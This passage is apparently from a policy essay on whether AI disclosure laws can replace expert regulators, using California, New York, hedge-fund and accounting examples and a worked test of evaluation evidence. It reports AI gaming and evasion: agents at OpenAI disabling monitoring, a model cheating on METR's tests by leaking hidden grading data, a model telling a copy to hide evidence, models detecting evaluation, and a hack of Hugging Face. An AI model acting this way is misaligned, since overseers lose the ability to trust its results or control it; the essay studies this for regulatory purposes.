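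OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. According to OpenAI, the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model has high cyber ability and can also work on its own for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work on its own for that long.

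A lawyer could work through much of this dispute. The framework is public, lawyers can argue over its wording, and a clarification published alongside the release is weaker evidence of what the company had promised than one published months earlier. But if OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on whether the model could work independently for long periods, and someone has to test that or judge the company's evidence. The good-faith exception might not settle the case, because it applies to misleading statements and the complaint also alleged a failure to follow the framework.

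The Attorney General's later public actions against OpenAI, a subpoena and a lawsuit, concerned other events. The complaint may have been investigated in private, but it has not led to a public ruling on how precisely a framework must bind the company that wrote it.

### The expert body that California dropped

California considered a specialist regulator before settling for disclosure. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047. Its early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division in state government to review developers' yearly certifications and advise the Attorney General on possible breaches. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division and gave part of its role to a Board of Frontier Models. Wiener said the amendments responded to concerns from industry, including Anthropic, which had objected to the division.

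Under SB 1047, the board would have issued guidance, updated the rules on which models the law covered and set standards for auditors. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and show unredacted records to the Attorney General on request. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state would have had to judge which risks were unreasonable. For a first offence, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for repeat offences. For the cheapest models the bill covered, which cost about $100 million to train, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

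Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He worried that it could give the public a "false sense of security". His objections were about which models to regulate, not whether the state needed experts, and he cited expert-led federal and state work on AI risk with approval.

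A working group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Until September 2025, SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, with a summary sent to the Attorney General. The Attorney General would also have received incident reports and could have changed by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the committee, amendments responded to opponents' concerns by removing the audits and the power to change the law's scope. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

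Some of these changes reduced the state's need for experts as well as its supply of them. California does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because SB 53 does not let it block a release. This makes the smaller staff easier to defend than it would have been under SB 1047. But the state still has to review incident reports and prove that false statements are false, and it lost the auditors who would have helped. Anthropic praised the bill for applying the working group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure, but without the audits, most of the verifying falls to the Attorney General.

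### Who reads the reports?

California's governor requested two positions and $618,000 a year for OES in the 2026–27 budget, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The money was for setting up one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries of internal risk. The request does not mention analysing the reports or summaries, although the law requires OES to review developers' incident reports.

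The Attorney General's Department of Justice requested eight positions and about $2.2 million. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) had described these posts as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the department's consumer protection section, and had included further money for outside consultants. That estimate assumed that the department would receive and review the incident reports itself. The September amendments gave this job to OES, too late for official cost estimates of the bill to include the office's expenses. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests unchanged.

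A third agency, the Department of Technology, must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, with the first report due on 1 January 2027. Its budget request also includes assessing the risks that frontier models pose to California. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists the resources for this work as one IT manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants.

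These requests total 11 permanent posts, and none of the job descriptions is for someone who would test AI models. The EU's AI Office has 38 people in its safety team alone, though the office has far more to do. The consultants could include engineers, but the department would still need someone to choose them and judge their advice.

OES has more relevant skill than its two new positions suggest. The reporting portal is on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for digital security. The center's staff can presumably understand a report that hackers have stolen a model, or that a model has broken into another company's servers. They are less likely to know whether a company's biological tests were sound.

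The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, whose office must prove that a developer's statement is false, does not appear to think that submissions will be enough. In August 2025 legislators were considering SB 69, which would have required his department to build internal expertise in AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, citing an interview with Reuters, reported that his office would strengthen its in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation. SB 53 is not the only reason for the programme, which also responds to problems such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with children.

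Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. His group had found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, so a legal duty could produce a lot of new information. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well OES uses that information because the incident reports are confidential. The first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will combine them and leave out the companies' names.

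### Investigating OpenAI

The state's main response to the summer's incidents came from Attorney General Bonta. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, seeking answers to "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Commission also needed to ask follow-up questions, and the AI Act gave it a procedure for doing so. SB 53's duties include no comparable procedure for OES, so the Attorney General used his investigative powers.

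On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Neither that article nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a claim under SB 53. The state wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, which goes well beyond a $1 million penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

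The lawsuit offers some support for the idea that disclosure can replace expert staff, because lawyers could build a case from OpenAI's own publications without a laboratory. Bonta's complaint drew on several of the company's disclosures, including its admission that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

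But the lawyers were working after a public attack, with a victim that had described what happened. SB 53 is meant to help the state notice a danger beforehand, when the evidence may be one sentence in a quarterly summary. No court has accepted the allegations yet, and OpenAI's engineers can dispute the technical claims there. Bonta also complained that the full extent of the company's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months by then, so at least in his view, the law had not closed the gap between what the company knew and what the state knew.

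### New York's dedicated office

New York has a similar law, but a different body reads the disclosures. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The version legislators passed earlier that year gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul said the law she signed was based on SB 53, and CalMatters reported that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's wording. The agreed changes also reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

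Hochul's agreement with legislators created an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to assess large developers and report on them every year. California divides the equivalent jobs among an emergency agency, a law office and a technology department, none of which has AI developers as its main concern. A dedicated office can compare a company's reports with those of other companies and with its own from the year before, which would help the office notice omissions even before it hired an engineer.

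New York also requires developers to register from November 2026, before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office will therefore start with a list of companies that must send it documents, and California has no such list. Staff without technical training can pursue a company for a late report, but the office will need people who can judge a risk assessment if it is to do more than collect the reports.

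## What does the record of earlier disclosure laws show?

The disclosure duties in the AI Act and SB 53 are too new to have much of a record, but New York City has had a disclosure law for AI since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or pick people for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

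The posted summaries are mostly small tables of percentages, far easier to read than a frontier developer's model report. The law is therefore an easy test for an agency of generalists. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, works mostly on unfair business practices and workers' rights.

### How the law measures bias

New York City's rules express bias as a number that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the selection rate as the share of applicants in a group that the software moves forward. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

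In one of the notice's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 per cent. White applicants have the highest selection rate of any group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor calculates impact ratios in the same way for every racial and ethnic group, for men and women, and for combinations such as Asian women.

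Employment specialists in the United States often apply a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The tool in the example would pass. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on audit results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with this law, though it may be violating others.

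The city therefore never has to judge whether a tool is too biased to use. It mainly checks whether an audit exists, is recent enough, comes from an independent auditor and contains every figure the rules require. Most of these requirements are clear-cut.

New York City made the hard technical judgment earlier, when it decided what to ask for. Some tools score candidates instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these, the city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither measure reliably detects bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores.

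Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job. Five of the men score 90, five of the women score 55, and everyone else scores 40. The median is 47.5, so half the men and half the women score above it, and the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. If the employer then interviews the five highest scorers, all of them will be men. An official could read the employer's submission carefully and find nothing wrong, because the law required the wrong number. The city kept the median measure in its final rule.

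### Thirty-two companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that concluded the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

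The agency had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods they used, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that the agency neither followed the workbook nor consulted the technology office when deciding whether these companies had broken the law.

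The figure of 17 counts potential problems, and the agency declined to investigate them fully, so nobody has established how many were real breaches. The agency also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the 32 companies were not a random sample. The agency took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so employers that had ignored the law altogether were excluded.

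### Was the agency short of skill or effort?

Procedure and effort probably explain most of the difference between one problem and 17. Anyone can check whether a company has posted its results. An auditor is not independent if it helped develop the tool or has a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the software vendor, and an ordinary investigator can check that. The rules list the figures each summary must contain, so a checklist would catch a missing one.

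The Comptroller's auditors normally examine how public bodies manage their money and programmes, yet they found many more potential problems than the agency did in the same material. They may have had technical advice, since they interviewed staff at the technology office, but the agency could have asked for the same advice.

A lack of technical skill still played some part. The agency acknowledged that its technical ability was limited, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), and it did not consistently ask the technology office whether particular tools fell under the law. This can be hard to determine, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An investigator has to find out how a score affects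 a decision in practice, and one who doesn't realise that this is a technical question is unlikely to ask for help.

Reading some of the tables also takes basic statistics. In another of the city's examples, only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33, low enough to suggest bias. If two more of the women had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.56, so a reader has to know how little a sample of twelve can prove. A statistician on call could supply that knowledge, which is well short of in-house expertise as defined at the start.

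A third explanation is that the agency had too few people of any kind. It told the Comptroller that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026) describes chronic understaffing in 2024, when 40 staff dealt with thousands of complaints and hundreds of investigations. The 40 were probably only part of the agency's staff, because WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) puts the total at 450. Hiring AI engineers would not have been the obvious remedy for an office struggling to answer complaints.

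The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, to strengthen its reviews of bias audits, and to use interviews, system documentation and software demonstrations. It would not commit to looking for breaches that no one has complained about, or to finding out why it receives so few complaints.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since hired specialists as well. In September 2026 its commissioner, Samuel Levine, announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. That is almost as many people as the EU has in its AI safety team. According to a job notice, a technologist at the department will analyse companies' data and technical documentation to identify violations and check whether businesses' claims are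 valid.

The failures under Local Law 144 are only part of the reason for the new division. Levine came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and the division will work on all of the agency's cases. One of its first jobs comes from a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged underpayment. DoorDash must set up a monitoring system, which the division will use to look for violations. The system includes a platform where workers can send details of their trips directly to the agency, so the analysts will have evidence that does not come from the company.

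### What the published audits left out

A more diligent agency would still have lacked some of the facts it needed. Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law, and no one outside the company can tell which.

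Researchers who later collected 116 of the audits found serious weaknesses. Many candidates' race or sex was missing from the data, auditors combined data in ways that outsiders could not untangle, and some used test data in questionable ways. The required measures also did not reflect how employers use the tools. Most of the reported results did not suggest a breach of the four-fifths rule, but when the researchers allowed for the missing data, they showed that many tools could be in breach.

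The city's first example shows how this can happen. The calculation leaves out 250 people the tool assessed whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose 30 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and none were white. The selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 out of 420, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.78, just below the four-fifths line. The rules require employers to publish the number of unknowns, so a reader could ask whether they would change the ratio, but could not find out from the published table.

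Pooled data can hide a disparity at one employer. The rules let employers share one audit based on pooled records, as long as each employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. The other employers in the pool together select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can post it as its own. An official would need that employer's separate records to see the disparity.

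As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, the city's rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore test the same tool and report different results. To know which was right, an agency would need the underlying data and someone able to analyse it.

### The London Whale

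Specialist bank supervisors have also overlooked warnings that a bank sent them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on complex derivatives that its London traders had bought. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) presents the findings of a joint investigation by Democratic and Republican staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

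JPMorgan sent its main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reports showing that the bank had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. OCC officials told the Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

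Spotting that a bank has broken a risk limit takes little skill. If the limit is $100 million and the reported risk is $130 million, a clerk can see the breach and count how often breaches happen. The OCC seems to have lacked a rule requiring someone to act after a certain number of breaches. Supervisors could have written that rule without knowing anything about derivatives.

The second warning was harder to interpret because the bank changed the way it measured risk during the same period. Suppose a new formula gives a risk of $70 million for the same positions that the old one put at $130 million. The breach disappears from the report although the bank is in as much danger as before, so a reader has to check whether the bank has reduced its positions or only changed the formula. When Senator Carl Levin asked an OCC official whether the new risk measurements should have been a red flag,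 the official said yes. This suggests that the OCC's staff could have understood the warning, though the official was speaking after the bank had lost $6.2 billion, when the warning was easier to recognise.

The bank also concealed some facts from the OCC. Managers pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months, according to Mother Jones. Senate investigators found that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, at one point ordered the bank to stop sending the OCC its daily profit and loss reports, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The investigators also found emails in which one of the bank's engineers explained how to rearrange its models to mask the growing risk. Nobody can be sure that a more attentive OCC would have prevented the losses, but even a generalist could have asked the bank why the daily reports had stopped.

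AI developers also choose how to measure their own risks, and a developer could replace a test that its new model fails with one that it passes. The EU's Code and SB 53 both require companies to report important changes, which would at least prompt a regulator to ask about them. The OCC had similar prompts and a staff of professional bank supervisors, so it was better placed than the US car-safety regulator, which had to borrow engineers from NASA to examine Toyota's software. The OCC's failure therefore gives little support to the idea that disclosure can replace experts or that hiring experts is enough.

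### Hedge funds and their investors

The best evidence for relying on disclosure comes from hedge funds, which are investment funds open mainly to institutions and wealthy people. In this market, private investors do much of the reading. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, studied whether regulation made these funds report their results more honestly.

Honigsberg studied three changes in the law and found that regulation reduced misreporting by hedge funds. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule requiring many hedge funds to register with it for the first time. A court later struck down the rule, according to Columbia Business School's account of an earlier version of the research, and mandatory regulation then returned. Three changes are stronger evidence than one because a general trend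 toward honesty would be unlikely to reverse when regulation ended and resume when it returned.

The funds had to disclose facts about how they were run, rather than better figures about their performance. Much of the regime was "comply or explain", so a fund could ignore a governance rule if it admitted that it was doing so. In a draft of the study, Honigsberg (2018) reported that the disclosure rules led funds to change their internal governance. This is probably because a fund that has to tell wealthy clients that it lacks a basic safeguard may find it easier to adopt the safeguard than to explain its absence.

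This strongly supports the case for substitution. Funds changed their behaviour because they had to disclose a few plain facts that people with money at stake could read. The government did not have to work out whether each fund's returns were genuine. A 2016 draft by Honigsberg, as summarised on a Stanford Law School page, credited the improvement to disclosure requirements rather than more intense enforcement.

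However, the study does not show that disclosure works without any enforcement. Registration brought funds under the SEC's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules, so a fund that lied on its forms risked punishment. Other researchers who examined two of the same legal changes also found that regulation reduced misreporting, and that the effect was stronger where the SEC's examiners were more experienced and where a fund was closer to one of its regional offices. If disclosure to investors alone had reduced misreporting, the examiners' experience should have made little difference.

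Some AI disclosure already resembles disclosure under the hedge fund rules. For example, the EU Code calls for outside evaluators' reports or an explanation of why there are none, and a company may hire evaluators to avoid an embarrassing explanation. But hedge fund investors read disclosures because they could lose their own money, and they can move it if they dislike what they read. Most of the people a catastrophic AI failure would harm are not the developer's customers, so they can't respond to a disclosure by taking their business elsewhere.

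### New accounting rules in the same year

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) reports a less encouraging result. It studies the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules that many countries made compulsory for listed companies. Supporters expected clearer accounts to make shares more liquid, meaning easier and cheaper to trade. Earlier research had found improvements around the time of the switch, and the paper examines what caused them.

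The difficulty was that some countries had strengthened enforcement of their accounting rules at about the same time. The study therefore compared companies that had experienced both changes with companies that had experienced only one. The table below summarises the results.

| | Country changed its enforcement | Country did not change its enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Company switched to IFRS | Shares became more liquid, in five EU countries | Little evidence of improvement, even in countries with strong legal systems |
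| Company did not switch | Similar improvement | Basis for comparison |

In these results, better enforcement improved liquidity with or without the new accounting standards, which did little on their own. The paper concluded that the change in standards seemed to have had little effect on liquidity.

Other economists disagreed about how much the comparison could prove. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, thought the same evidence suggested that the enforcement changes and the new standards had both contributed. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, noted that the original study left three possible causes open: enforcement, the new standards and unobserved factors. The five countries chose to strengthen enforcement, and whatever led them to do so may also have helped their stock markets.

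The accounting study does not flatly contradict Honigsberg's. Companies that switched to IFRS were already publishing accounts under other rules, whereas many hedge funds had previously disclosed almost nothing, and a first disclosure may well matter more than an improved one. The hedge fund information is also easier to check. A fund either has an outside auditor or it doesn't, but accounts contain hundreds of judgments about what assets are worth and when to count income, and a company can get these wrong even if it fills in every line.

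AI developers' submissions contain both kinds of information. The name of an outside evaluator is like a hedge fund's governance disclosure, and a customer, journalist or rival can check it with an email. A developer's conclusion that its model cannot help someone build a weapon is more like a valuation in a company's accounts, since it depends on many choices that the reader doesn't see. The accounting study suggests that companies take such choices more seriously when someone with authority may examine them. The study did not measure the enforcers' skill, but checking company accounts requires accounting expertise.

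## What does it take to check a reported evaluation result?

An invented example can show the hidden choices behind a developer's safety conclusion. Suppose a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on a new model, and the section on cyberattacks includes this sentence: "The model failed all 20 attempts to break into our simulated company network, so the risk is low." Assume the model really did fail all 20 times, so the official reading the report only has to decide whether the conclusion follows.

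### What 20 failures can prove

The official can start with arithmetic that requires no knowledge of AI. If the model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. A model that can never break in will always fail all 20, but a model that breaks in once every 20 attempts on average will also do so about 36 per cent of the time.

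After 20 straight failures, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate is the value of p at which that result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. The test gives good grounds for rejecting success rates above 14 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 5 per cent.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that all 20 attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
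|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 36% | 64% | 99% |
| 14% | 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, a criminal who used it 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once. The number of attempts a criminal can make depends on the type of attack. A hacker can attack dozens of companies in a day, while someone who needs weeks of laboratory work for each attempt cannot try very often. If the AI Office wanted 95 per cent confidence that the success rate was no higher than 1 per cent, the developer would have to report 299 failures in a row.

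The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the developer gave the model the same instruction 20 times and got nearly the same response each time, the test was closer to a single attempt and provides much less evidence.

A lawyer could learn all this in an afternoon, and an agency could put the formula in a spreadsheet. But the formula works only if the 20 attempts are a fair sample of what the model can do, and it takes someone who understands the test to tell whether they are.

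### The questions an expert would ask

An expert would probably first ask how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This effort is called elicitation. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that scores can change with the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power it uses to answer. A test result is therefore better evidence of a model's minimum ability than of its maximum.

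Suppose the developer replies that it gave the model one written instruction, an hour for each attempt and no hacking tools. A real attacker would supply tools and allow more time. The upper bound of 14 per cent therefore applies only under the developer's test conditions. Even 299 failures under those conditions would reveal little about what the model could do with tools and more time.

The expert would also want to know which version of the model the developer tested and whether its safeguards were on. A model that refuses to attack a network fails the test, but its refusal is no evidence that it lacks the ability. Users may later find a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. For this reason, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state both facts in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. If the developer's logs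 show that the model refused 12 of the 20 requests, it made only eight real attempts, and eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31 per cent.

A reader must also check whether the task measures the ability that people fear. The simulated network might lack the careless employees and outdated servers that make real break-ins possible, so a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. A short description may not include enough detail to judge this. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 listed a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to reason and plan. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that test results can also be misleading because recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

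The developer also had to decide what counted as a success. Suppose it required the model to take control of the entire network within an hour. In three of the eight real attempts, the model stole an administrator's password before running out of time. The developer would record these as failures, but an expert would see them as a sign that the model might succeed given two hours.

The developer also chooses how many successes would have made the risk more than low. If it did not settle this before the test, it could have called the risk low after almost any result. Reed and colleagues looked in three leading model reports for concrete conditions that would have changed a company's conclusion, and found none.

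Human performance can help a reader interpret a model's score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They also noted that the humans had taken a harder version of one test than the model had. An official without training in the field would be unlikely to notice that the report lacked a human comparison, or that the test versions differed in the one added later.

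Finally, the expert would ask what the developer left out. Suppose it built five simulated networks, made 20 attempts on each, and reported only a network on which the model never succeeded. The submission would look the same as if the developer had tested only that network. If the true success rate was 5 per cent on all five, the chance of 20 straight failures would be 36 per cent on a given network, but 89 per cent on at least one of the five.

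Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They argue for independent audits, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem, but Reed and colleagues also found that no report fully described its elicitation.

In this example the developer has answered every question honestly, and the model did fail 20 times. But the evidence consists of eight real attempts, made without tools on one of five networks, and three of them came close to succeeding. An expert would conclude that this test cannot show whether the risk is high or low, and that somebody needs to run a better one.

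Disclosure duties reduce the expertise needed to ask these questions, because much the same questions apply to nearly every evaluation. The STREAM checklist lists 28, and a lawyer at the AI Office could copy them into a request for information. But if the developer answers that it used "a standard set of tools", the lawyer will not know whether those are the tools a competent attacker would use.

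### Three scores from the same test

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

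METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that explained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

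| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval is so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time human work.

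A company that submitted only the 11.3-hour figure would be telling the truth and would have followed METR's usual method. Transformer noted that this score puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the market. But an official who saw only this figure would not know that METR had made a choice, or how much that choice affected the score.

The most useful score depends on what the regulator wants to know. Cheating counts as a failure if the question is whether the model can do a programmer's work as instructed, but it is the most important part of the result if the worry is that the model might get around its restrictions. The behaviour METR found resembles, on a smaller scale, the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later.

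METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded from other scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model would not allow companies to fully automate AI research. METR's experts could make a judgment because they knew what other evidence to use when the main test failed. They also believe that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could report different results for the same model and tasks.

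Reports of bad behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents of the model misbehaving inside the company, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, but said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If reported incidents fell from fifty in one year to five in the next, an official would need to find out whether the company had solved the problem or its monitoring no longer worked.

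### How specialists grade published reports

Several groups of specialists have graded the reports that developers publish, which gives some idea of what a regulator would receive. Reed and colleagues checked the chemical and biological risk tests in the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, all published in spring 2025, against the STREAM checklist. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time.

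For most of the tests, two analysts independently decided whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then discussed any disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies and considered their objections before finalising the grades. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time.

The best-documented test in each report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including criteria met only in part. But 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met in at least one of the reports, so companies could fill many of the gaps by copying their competitors. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and fully describing the elicitation.

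Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, all now more than a year old, and had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The EU's Code of Practice has since closed one of the gaps for the AI Office by requiring random samples. A more lasting finding is that the analysts, who had helped write the checklist, still had to judge whether a report met it, and accepted that reasonable people might grade the same report differently.

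These grades measure whether a developer describes its tests properly, and a developer can fully describe a bad test. Checking for missing information is becoming very cheap. The system in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses language models to find a developer's published documents and score their completeness, and it assessed 50 models for less than $3 in total. A small office of generalists could use something similar to find the obvious gaps in every submission. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting evaluation results in a common format, includes a warning about "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high completeness score as proof that their tests are good.

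The automated system put Elon Musk's company xAI among the leading companies, which scored about 80 per cent, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it an F. For the index, seven experts reviewed public materials, including model reports, and graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The two results do not contradict each other, because the index appeared half a year later and also covers matters such as governance and preparations for severe failures. But an official who had only the first result would have a much better impression of xAI than one who had only the second.

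Other specialists have gone further and judged whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Google DeepMind published a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

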